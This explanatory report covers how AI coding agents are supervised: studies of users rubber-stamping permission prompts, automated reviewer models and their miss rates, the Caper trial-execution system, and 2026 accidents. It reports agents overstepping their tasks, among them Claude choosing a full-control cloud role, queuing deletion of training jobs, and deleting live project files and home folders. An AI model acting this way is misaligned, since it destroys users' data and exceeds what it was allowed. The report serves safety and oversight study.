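People also give the agent more freedom as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops). Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users supervise differently, letting the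 agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is probably part of the explanation, but the interruptions are weak evidence that anyone was watching for danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some corrections may have stopped a harmful command, but that was not among the five common reasons Anthropic lists. Users who have turned off the prompts can object only by interrupting, so interruptions might rise even if attention didn't. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that experienced users still let more than 90% of turns run uninterrupted. An interruption often comes too late to prevent a deletion, which can finish before the user has read the command.

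Programmers differ in how carefully they say they answer permission prompts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that answering prompts defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

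About three-quarters of these practitioners, however, looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 23.4% would never let an agent delete anything. One interviewee said an agent working in a confined environment had asked to delete the computer's C drive. A prompt is a real safeguard for someone like this interviewee, who questions such requests and prefers to do any justified deletion by hand.

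Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Among the other developers, the figure was 67%, too small a difference to rule out chance. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavier use doesn't seem to fully explain it. The survey can't show that awareness makes people careless, but it suggests that adding another warning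 to the manual would achieve little.

### The test with 1,053 testers

These figures don't measure how often a person would stop a dangerous command that appeared among harmless ones. Anthropic tried to measure this directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew only that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, not which behaviour the study measured.

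Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. The vendor recorded each tester's answer. Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer on the same commands.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and neither blocked 110.

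| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the reviewer would have added little in this test. It would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone. That is a gain of about half a percentage point, and it would have required a prompt at every step. People caught 15% of the commands that the reviewer caught but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well.

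The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but part of it could be because testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts and so made up more of the later group.

Even early in the session, however, testers let through about five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue is not the main problem in these results. Shorter sessions or a rest between prompts would not lower that early rate. Some testers may have picked up the habit of clicking "yes" from other software, where few people read or understand the permission screens they accept, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes.

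The prompt itself is often a poor basis for a decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few involved both). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script does. Uninformative prompts can't fully explain the testers' results, though, because Anthropic describes the planted commands as clearly dangerous.

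This study calls for caution because Anthropic commissioned it to test its own product and published the results in the announcement that it was making the automated reviewer the default. Anthropic also benefits when customers let the agent run longer. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was or whether the commands resembled those Anthropic had used to develop the reviewer.

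The testers had little to lose, since the files weren't theirs. A person whose photographs are in `old-laptop` would probably notice that name in a prompt, and would know things about their own project that a hired tester could not. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care. The real rate on people's own computers could well be higher than 13.6%, but it would have to be more than six times higher to match the reviewer's.

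The study also measured ordinary attention rather than careful review. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand, switching to the automated reviewer was "arguably a regression". The test results are consistent with this, but they suggest that few people review every action carefully, at least on someone else's project.

The test also doesn't measure how often the reviewer blocks harmless commands. A reviewer that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. But Anthropic had tried an earlier version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them.

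People may also take more risks once the prompts are gone. The testers approved 910 dangerous commands and the reviewer allowed 116, about an eighth as many. The benefit would disappear if automatic approval led people to run agents so much more that the agents attempted eight times as many dangerous commands. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted automatic approval submit about 25% more code changes for review, which is far less than an eightfold increase in work. But the danger could grow faster than the amount of work, because people may also hand over riskier jobs.

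### A second model in the user's place

Anthropic calls the arrangement auto mode and introduced it as a preview in March 2026. A second model checks proposed actions in place of the user and tries to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode also suspends the broadest allow rules, such as the one for every `python` command, while it is on.

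Anthropic gives three examples from its own offices, all stopped by the reviewer. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 containers and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs in progress on hundreds of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. In the third, someone requested read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. In each case, Claude went well beyond what anyone had asked for while trying to finish the job, with no attacker involved.

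From August 14, 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans began in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another mode. In late October the company began extending it to most of its other Claude apps on those plans. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan when used in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Users can still switch to manual approval, which Anthropic recommends for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

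OpenAI released its equivalent for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the sandbox stays in place, and the second model answers only the requests to go beyond it that would otherwise have gone to the user. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 that needed approval and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask a person after the other three, so users faced three prompts instead of 720.

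In Codex, the second model reviews requests to act outside a sandbox, while the operating system limits everything that runs inside it. If the sandbox permits a deletion, such as that of `notes.txt` in the recipe project, the model doesn't review it. Claude Code has a sandbox too, but a user who doesn't turn it on depends much more on the second model's judgement.

That judgement is fallible. In March, Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, and OpenAI's missed about 10% of similar artificial cases that OpenAI had created. Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates on deliberately vague requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 81% for Claude Code, and *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 54% to 93% across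 three products. Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee, and Anthropic still advises people to check Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to systems that a business depends on.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real Claude Code sessions that its safety software had flagged for review in May and June 2026, using only those from customers who had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured how serious any harm was, with 0 for something easily reversed, such as overwriting a scratch file, and 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a live company database. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

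Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm rated 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found that auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity it tested.

This supports the result from the paid testers, because it comes from real projects with real losses. But nobody randomly assigned users to a mode, so the two groups may have differed from the start. If people followed Anthropic's advice to use manual approval for sensitive work, Claude had more opportunities to do serious damage in the manual sessions. The auto sessions could instead have been riskier, because Anthropic recommends auto mode for long tasks, which have more steps that can go wrong.

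Counting only flagged sessions could also skew the comparison. Anthropic doesn't explain what triggers a flag. If the software flags an auto-mode session whenever the reviewer blocks something, even when no harm follows, that would add many harmless sessions to the auto-mode group and lower its percentage without making anyone safer. Users also can't work out from these percentages how likely an ordinary session is to end in serious harm, since most sessions are presumably never flagged.

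A better test would randomly assign willing users to manual approval or auto mode, let them work on their own projects for several weeks, and count the accidents in all their sessions. No one has yet run such a test. The existing evidence favours the automated reviewer over a person who approves prompts without reading them, but it doesn't show how the automated reviewer compares with a person who reads a few important prompts.

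### Plans, commands or irreversible acts

If most people won't read hundreds of commands, the few decisions they do make should be ones they can judge. A plan is a promising candidate. It arrives once, near the start, in ordinary language. For the full disk, it might read:

1. Measure the folders in the home directory.
2. Empty the caches.
3. Delete `old-laptop`, which looks like leftovers from an earlier computer.
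4. Report how much space is free.

A user who remembers the photographs would probably stop at step 3, even without knowing what `rm -rf` means. Rejecting the plan also rules out the whole idea, whereas if the user refuses one `rm` command, the agent can still propose another that does the same thing. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users choose between refusing an action and refusing an approach.

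Plans also cover what programmers most often object to. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. This helps explain why people reject so many plans, but it also means the 39% figure doesn't measure how well they spot danger, since many of those users may have wanted a different design.

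A plan can't cover what the agent discovers later. If step 3 read "delete leftovers from old computers", the user might approve it without thinking of `old-laptop`. The agent may also depart from the plan, and half of Wu's respondents had intervened because an agent changed more than they had requested. Checking the work partway through can help with both problems. In a 48-person experiment, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that asking people to confirm at intermediate points, instead of only at the end, cut the time to finish a task by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. This presumably saved time because people caught mistakes before the agent built on them.

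Asking only about irreversible acts would reduce prompts much further. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a job with 300 steps would produce two or three prompts. The figure is rough, because a model did the labelling and the sample covered many kinds of agent, not just those on personal computers. A clean-up job would produce more prompts, because it would contain far more deletions than average.

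Someone or something has to decide which actions are irreversible. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an experimental system in which a model makes this decision. The model is instructed to ask the user about anything irreversible or potentially harmful, and whenever it is unsure. Claude Code also has a short fixed list of actions that it won't approve automatically in any mode, including recognised commands to remove certain critical folders. Such a list is predictable, but it can't include every folder that someone cares about. A model can consider more of the circumstances, though it may misjudge them.

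Reversibility is also hard to judge. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts actions into those that can be reversed exactly, those that can only be compensated for, those that are difficult to recover from and those that are irreversible. It argues that an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone. The user also needs the earlier version, permission to restore it and a tested way to do so, and restoring it must not destroy later work. When the researchers replayed recorded agent actions under a version of their rules, the rules covered more risks but slightly increased the number of prompts about harmless actions. Asking only about irreversible actions may therefore save fewer prompts than one would expect from the 0.8% figure.

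Making the act reversible first often helps. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs and the recycle bin where they can. In the disk example, the agent could move every folder it wants to delete to the recycle bin. That frees no space yet, but it turns perhaps 30 deletions into one irreversible decision, whether to empty the bin. The user can look through it first and put `old-laptop` back.

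Users could also set rules before the work starts, so they don't have to make decisions during it, but the evidence on this is mixed. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that the participants wrote themselves blocked less overstepping than approving each action or leaving the review to a model. When they could set a standing rule, participants mostly chose "ask", and they often approved actions that went too far when the agent asked.

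Yang and colleagues got a much better result from a different kind of rule. They added a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to change, such as only files in the development area that belonged to a particular person and project. In the original runs, 132 of the 143 actions that counted as going too far had broken a limit the request didn't state. With the limits stated, the automated reviewers missed 8–26% of those actions, down from 67–92%. When the agents repeated the tasks from the beginning with the extra sentence, they proposed no such actions.

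The difference probably comes from who wrote the rules. Yang and colleagues took theirs from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, while Yan's participants had the difficult task of anticipating problems themselves. Still, a user can easily copy the useful part of Yang's rules by writing "Delete only caches and old installers, and leave everything else alone" instead of "Free some space". The agent, the reviewer and the user then work from the same limit, and nobody has to foresee every possible mistake.

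For most work on a personal computer, it makes sense for the user to state the limits and approve the plan, and for a sandbox and an automated reviewer to handle ordinary commands. The user should still decide on the few irreversible actions, and the prompts for these need to describe the effect as well as the command. Many people would approve `rm -rf ~/old-laptop` after an afternoon of approving other commands. They would be more likely to stop if the only prompt of the day read, "Permanently delete `old-laptop`? It contains 60 gigabytes of photographs, and I found no other copy."

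## Files deleted by coding agents in 2026: causes, recovery and liability

In August and September 2026, three developers reported that Claude, working as a coding agent, had destroyed files they needed. One had asked for a backup, another for tidier temporary folders and the third for a fresh test copy of a project. Each time, Claude deleted files that the job did not involve.

### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

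In the September accident, a developer was using Claude Code on a Windows computer to repair software that analyses historical stock options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the developer had told Claude Code to make its repairs on copies and leave the working files alone. The first ten jobs went well. The eleventh was to rebuild the "mirror", a test copy of the project.

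Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, describes what went wrong. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so Claude wrote and ran a script of its own to delete the old one. The mirror contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder that points to another folder. It looks ordinary, but whatever a program does inside it happens to the files in the other place. A small part of such a mirror might look like this:

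```
mirror\notes.txt    an ordinary file
mirror\prices       a junction that leads to live\prices
```

Claude's script followed each junction into the live project and deleted the files there. Removing only the junction `mirror\prices` would have left `live\prices` untouched. Programmers also make the mistake of following junctions when deleting files. Python's usual test for a link does not detect junctions, and Python had no separate test for them until 2023.

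The script deleted 55,550 files, according to its log. Of these, 7,332 were in the old mirror, and the developer believes the other 48,218 belonged to the live project. The script deleted more than 500 files a second and had finished by the time Claude told the developer to stop and read, saying it had broken something.

An approval prompt would probably not have helped, because deleting the old mirror was part of the job. The user would have had to read the script and notice that it didn't check for junctions. A sandbox that let Claude change only the `mirror` folder would have worked, since the operating system checks the file a path finally leads to. But Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not run on Windows without WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows.

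### A profile folder mistaken for a misplaced backup

The backup accident came to light in early August. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that a developer asked Claude to back up their system. Claude wrongly concluded that it had put the backup in the wrong place, and tried to correct this with the following command:

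`rm -rf "/c/Users/harih/"`

Claude deleted a user's profile folder, the Windows equivalent of a home folder, and then replied, "Sorry, typo." It had apparently mistaken the folder for a stray copy because its command line, which imitates Unix, wrote the address as `/c/Users/harih` instead of the usual Windows form, `C:\Users\harih`.

The developer wrote that Claude had deleted the "entire drive", but this command would delete only one person's profile. Even so, Windows keeps most people's documents and pictures there. Claude could have avoided this by making a second backup in the right place and leaving the supposed extra copy for the user to delete.

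### A safety test on the real home folder

Sebastien Guillemot was tired of agents filling `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files, with gigabytes of data. In a social media thread, *Bad news*, Guillemot (2026) describes asking Claude Fable for a system that would give each agent its own part of `/tmp` and clear it afterwards. He told Claude that its first script was over-complicated, and Claude then started an unrequested critical review of its own design.

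The review twice triggered Anthropic's safety classifier, software that checks for dangerous requests, which moved the work from Fable to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8, an older model. Opus 4.8 correctly identified that a link inside `/tmp` could lead a clean-up script to delete files elsewhere, much as the junctions did a month later. It wrote a "safe" deletion script that was supposed to reject any target outside `/tmp`, but when it tested the script with a command to delete Guillemot's home folder, the script did not reject the command.

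Accounts of the fault differ. According to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026), the safety check correctly rejected the home folder, but a later step, meant to remove the test's temporary files, reused the variable that still held the home folder's path. Guillemot, in a shorter account, says the protection itself failed. Both accounts include the bad decision to test a deletion using the path of a folder full of real files.

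Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* suggests that the change of model may have contributed. Nobody knows whether Fable would have written a better test, though it is reasonable to worry about giving a risky job to a weaker model halfway through. A safer test would have used a separate user account or a container holding only worthless files. Pointing `$HOME` at a temporary folder would have been less safe, because that is how GPT-5.6 came to delete several real home folders.

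### What outsiders can confirm

In a similar accident in 2025, Google's coding agent Antigravity deleted everything on a user's D: drive while the user was trying to build an app, according to Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part*. The Register, a technology news site, reports that the user had wanted it to clear a cache, but its deletion command targeted the top of the drive instead of the project's cache folder.

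| Accident | Permissions in force | What the user recovered | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live project, September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown, but there was no current copy on another computer | None known |
| Profile folder, August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | None known |
| 700 GB home folder, August 2026 | Unknown | Many files, from GitHub and from fragments on the disk | None known |
| Google Antigravity, 2025 | "Turbo" mode, which runs commands without asking | Recovery software could not restore photographs and videos | Google said it was investigating |

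The evidence for all four accidents comes mainly from the people who had them. Antipov writes that nobody has independently confirmed how many files the September developer lost. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* put "allegedly" in its headline, and the Reddit post it relied on is gone. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* leaves out "allegedly", but its source is TechRadar, so it adds no evidence.

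An agent's account of its mistake is also weak evidence, because the model writes it from the text in the conversation and may give a plausible explanation that is wrong. The script's log and the exact `rm` command are more useful because another programmer can use them to check whether the commands would have done what the developer described. They would have, so the causes are believable, though the size of the losses is uncertain.

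Other reports describe the same kind of mistake with OpenAI's models. Gizmochina (2026) describes a Codex script that was meant to delete Python's cache folders but emptied the user's F: drive instead. When PowerShell, a Windows command line, passed the command to another, cmd.exe, the backslashes the script had put before its quotation marks reduced the folder's address to a single backslash, which Windows reads as the top of the current drive. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports losing about 240 gigabytes after asking Codex to move a downloaded project from one drive to another.

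### Why these reports cannot give an accident rate

Calculating the accident rate requires the number of accidents and the number of sessions in which one could have happened. The agents' makers have a count of sessions but do not publish it. Suppose agents wrongly deleted important files 1,000 times in a month. If people ran 10 million sessions that month, the rate would be 1 in 10,000, and someone who ran five sessions a day could expect an accident every five or six years. If they ran a billion sessions, the same person could expect one about every 550 years.

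The number of accidents is unknown. Someone who restores a folder in five minutes has little reason to post about it, and losing an employer's data is a good reason to keep quiet. Some people won't notice a missing folder for months. News sites prefer stories with large numbers and an apology written by the agent. Several articles may describe the same accident, and a few stories may be exaggerated or invented.

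Companies' figures don't fill this gap. OpenAI cited a "handful of reports" about GPT-5.6 without giving the number of sessions, and Anthropic's harm rates cover only sessions that its software had flagged.

Even a reliable rate would need to be compared with the rate for people, who also delete files by accident and write clean-up scripts that follow links into the wrong folder. An agent that made one serious mistake in 10,000 sessions might be safer than its user doing the same work by hand, or several times more dangerous. The comparison also has to allow for speed, because an agent that does ten times as much work in a day can be safer per task and still cause more losses per year.

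The makers of coding agents could estimate much more accurately how often unrequested deletions happen by sampling sessions at random, with users' consent, and counting them. They could also ask those users a week later whether anything was missing, and publish the results separately for each permission mode. Until someone does this, accident reports are useful mainly for finding causes. For example, one believable report is enough to justify adding a check for junctions (Windows links from one folder to another).

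### Backups and version control

How much people recovered after these accidents depended on where else their files were stored. In November 2026, Claude deleted a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude of the University of Chicago, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Baude recovered them through Dropbox, which keeps deleted files for a limited time. Guillemot had many projects on GitHub and used Codex to piece together others from fragments on the disk.

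Deleted files can sometimes be recovered, at least in fragments, because deletion usually removes only the record of where a file is, and the contents survive until something overwrites them. But many solid-state drives clear the freed space soon afterwards. Docker's blog describes a Mac user whose agent ran `rm -rf` on the home folder. The drive had cleared the space before anyone tried to recover the files, so the user's family photographs were lost.

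A backup has to be a separate copy of the files, stored where the agent cannot change it. The September mirror was not a full copy, because 614 of its folders were pointers to the originals. An agent with the user's permissions can usually erase a backup disk that is always plugged in. An unplugged disk is safe from the agent, as is a backup service that keeps old versions and requires a separate login to delete them.

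Version control protects less than many programmers assume. Git can't restore a file that the user never added to it, such as `notes.txt` in the recipe project, and programmers usually exclude passwords, databases and large data files on purpose. The `.git` folder is also inside the project, so one careless command can delete both the files and their history.

Git keeps a list of file names, called the index, separately from the saved contents. InternetUA reports that in the September incident the index survived but much of the saved content did not, so Git could still display thousands of names but could not restore the files. Sending the history to another computer with `git push` would have protected it. Many of the roughly 1,400 replies on Reddit blamed the developer for not doing this. That is good advice, but the developer had also told Claude not to change the live files.

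A snapshot records the state of a whole disk or folder at one moment, including the files that Git ignores. Some file systems can take a snapshot of 700 gigabytes in seconds, because they store only what changes afterwards. A user could take one before each session and restore it after an accident, though this loses any good work done since.

### Trying a command before keeping its effects

A program can also take a snapshot before every command and use it to decide whether to keep the result. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, called Caper. The paper starts from the fact that a command's text often does not show what the command will do. For example, `make clean` normally removes the temporary files produced by building a program, but what it deletes depends on the project's Makefile, and it could also remove the source code and the Git history. An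 automated reviewer given only the command cannot tell which will happen.

Caper handles each command in five steps:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent is working.
2. It runs the command there with the network off, and records the files it reads and changes, its attempts to connect and its output. The agent doesn't see the output yet.
3. It condenses the record into a short report, typically under a kilobyte.
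4. A second model compares the report with the user's request and allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that it can try something safer.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 ordinary programming requests that could easily lead to harm, such as deleted data or a leaked password. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each YoloFS-Ext task has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool, which shows whether a reviewer can tell harmful tools from harmless ones or just blocks many actions.

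| System | SABER: harm done | SABER: completed safely | Hidden danger: harm done | Hidden danger: completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS, which shows the agent its changes and lets it undo them | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

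Caper did the least harm of these systems on both sets. Part of the gap with auto mode could come from the surrounding software, because auto mode ran inside Claude Code and Caper did not. So Wu and colleagues also put Caper inside Claude Code in place of auto mode's reviewer, with the same agent and reviewing model. With Caper as its reviewer, Claude Code did harm in 10.0% of the SABER tasks instead of 14.8%. In the hidden-danger tasks the figure was 6.9% instead of 62.7%, so most of the improvement there seems to come from watching what commands do.

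Another experiment compared observing a command's effects with predicting them. When the reviewing model predicted the effects from the command and the files it used, the agent did harm in 3.9% of the hidden-danger tasks, slightly less often than with Caper. But the reviewer also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, and a user who faced that many false alarms would probably turn it off.

YoloFS leaves the decision to undo with the agent that caused the damage. In 36 of the 102 hidden-danger tasks, the agent never undid anything, and 33 of those tasks ended in harm. This supports having a separate reviewer decide whether changes become permanent. On SABER, slightly more harm occurred with YoloFS than with no approval at all. The paper attributes this to passwords the agent had already sent, but the difference is about ten tasks out of 682, and each system ran each task only once, so it could be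 chance.

With Caper, the agent safely completed 48.6% of SABER tasks, compared with 57.4% without any approval step, because it declined or paused more often. Each decision took about three seconds, plus half a second for the sandbox. Caper cost about 2 cents a task, according to the paper.

Its hidden dangers are also simpler than those a determined attacker would create. A malicious tool could detect that it was running in a trial and delay the damage, or spread the damage over several commands that each look harmless. Neither set of tasks includes an attacker who adapts in this way. Caper checks only commands, so it would not catch an agent that ruined a settings file with its editing tool.

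The method fits the deletions of 2026 well, though. If Caper had tried out Claude's clean-up script, its report would have included tens of thousands of deletions outside the mirror, and the reviewer would not have needed to know what a junction is. The same goes for the test that deleted Guillemot's home folder. But Wu and colleagues ran Caper only in containers. On someone's own computer, the snapshot would have to cover every folder the agent could change, and commands that need the internet would fail or require special treatment.

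### What the makers' terms promise

Auto-GPT's volunteer developers used a disclaimer to make the user bear the whole loss when files can't be recovered. The large companies' contracts leave the user with nearly all of it. In 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms limited its liability to $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous six months, whichever was more. OpenAI's terms for customers outside Europe had the same $100 minimum but counted payments over twelve months.

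Someone on a $20 monthly plan could recover at most $120 from Anthropic or $240 from OpenAI, and only after showing that the company was liable. Both companies' business terms generally cap liability at a year's fees. These limits apply only as far as the law allows, and European Union law will soon restrict them further.

### The EU's new product liability rules

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), a person can claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. They have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. Article 15 bars companies from excluding or limiting this liability by contract, so a $100 cap has no effect on such a claim.

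The new directive covers products that companies first put on the market after December 9, 2026, so the accidents of August and September fall under the 1985 directive. That directive did not mention software or data, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product under it. The new directive explicitly names software, and its introduction includes AI systems, whether they run on the user's computer or in the cloud.

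EU countries must write these rules into their own laws by the same date. The German justice ministry's 2025 draft, for instance, kept the starting date and added software to the definition of a product. If a country is late, its residents generally cannot sue a company on the directive alone, and its courts will keep applying the old national law, interpreting it in line with the directive where they can.

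Frequent updates make the starting date harder to apply. A program on sale in November 2026 stays under the old rules, but a substantial modification after December 9 can make it count as a new product. Coding agents change every few days and sometimes switch to a new model, so courts will have to decide which changes are substantial.

### A hobbyist's photographs

Suppose that in 2027 someone in France asks a newly released agent to free disk space, and it deletes `old-laptop`, the folder with the only copies of their family photographs. Article 6 of the EU's new Product Liability Directive covers the "destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes", so the photographs qualify. The new directive also removes the old one's €500 minimum for damaged property.

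The owner could claim the cost of recovering the files, such as a specialist's bill of €900. If they had a free backup, they would normally have no financial loss to claim. If nobody can recover the photographs, they are hard to value, because copies of family pictures have almost no market value. The directive leaves compensation for distress to national law, so an owner could receive more for the same loss in one country than another.

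The owner would also have to show that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts consider the product's instructions and warnings and how people can be expected to use it. The owner's case looks strong if the agent was on its standard settings and deleted a profile folder when asked for a backup. The maker would have a better defence if the user had turned on a mode with "dangerously" in its name. A court can also reduce the compensation if the user was partly at fault.

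An ordinary person would find it difficult to prove what happened inside a language model, so the directive eases the burden of proof. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include session records, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect when an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage. The company may escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. That would be hard to argue for accidental deletions, because users have been reporting them since at least 2025.

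### A company's code

If the same agent deletes a company's source code, the company cannot claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes, so a freelance programmer's claim would fail even though the programmer is a natural person. Baude's claim would probably fail for the same reason if he had lost his lecture notes in Europe.

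The rule for data is stricter than the rule for physical things. A laptop counts as private property unless its owner uses it exclusively for work, but the directive excludes data that the owner uses for work at all. A hobbyist who sells prints of some holiday photographs could lose the right to claim for those files. The September developer's claim would have depended on whether the stock-option analysis was for business or private purposes.

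A company therefore has to rely on its contract, its insurance and ordinary national negligence law. The European Commission had proposed separate rules to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew them in 2025. A large customer may be able to negotiate a liability limit higher than a year's fees. A small firm usually can't, and if the lost files belonged to a client, it may owe the client far more than it can recover from the agent's maker. A tested backup protects most businesses better than a legal claim does.

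### Open-source agents

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who published something like Pandora as a hobby would be exempt. OpenAI also publishes the source code of Codex's command-line program, but would not be exempt because it supplies the program as part of a business.

Many agents combine both kinds of software. A volunteer's free host program may send requests to a commercial model, and the fault could be in either. If the host program runs a sensible command in the wrong folder, the user probably has no claim under the directive against anyone. If the model proposed deleting the wrong folder, the user could try to hold its maker liable, but the maker might answer that a proper host program would have checked with the user first. Responsibility can be unclear even when companies make both parts.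 In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post on Google's forum for Antigravity, Saw_Moe reported losing a project. Google made the host program and Anthropic made the model. Google's staff apologised, passed the report to their engineers and recommended filing a bug report.

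## OpenClaw: an always-on assistant with access to a personal computer

Peter Steinberger, the developer who had run Claude Code on his Mac for two months without permission prompts, started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. It is a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Signal. The program was called Clawdbot until late January 2026, when Steinberger changed the name after trademark complaints from Anthropic. The project had about 388,000 stars on GitHub by August 26, 2026, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. A star is only a bookmark, so the number of people who run OpenClaw is unknown. In February 2026, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would take charge of the project.

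### From a text message to a command

OpenClaw's host program, the Gateway, runs constantly in the background. It handles logins, tracks conversations and passes messages along, according to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*. The model usually runs on a company's servers. When the owner sends a message from a phone, the Gateway forwards it to the model and carries out the tool requests that come back. Codex and Claude Code use the same cycle. The agent can run any command, read and write files, use the network and send messages.

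Suppose the owner is on a train and texts, "My disk is nearly full. Free some space." The agent measures the folders, decides that `old-laptop` is junk and, with the default settings, deletes it without asking. The owner learns about the deletion from a reply on their phone, and was not at the keyboard to stop it with Ctrl+C.

OpenClaw therefore combines Auto-GPT's loop with Pandora's 2023 approach of running on the user's machine whatever command the model sent. Its default is closer to Auto-GPT's continuous mode than to Auto-GPT's original step-by-step approval. OpenClaw's documentation describes running commands without approval as the normal setting for a single trusted owner and calls it "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself".

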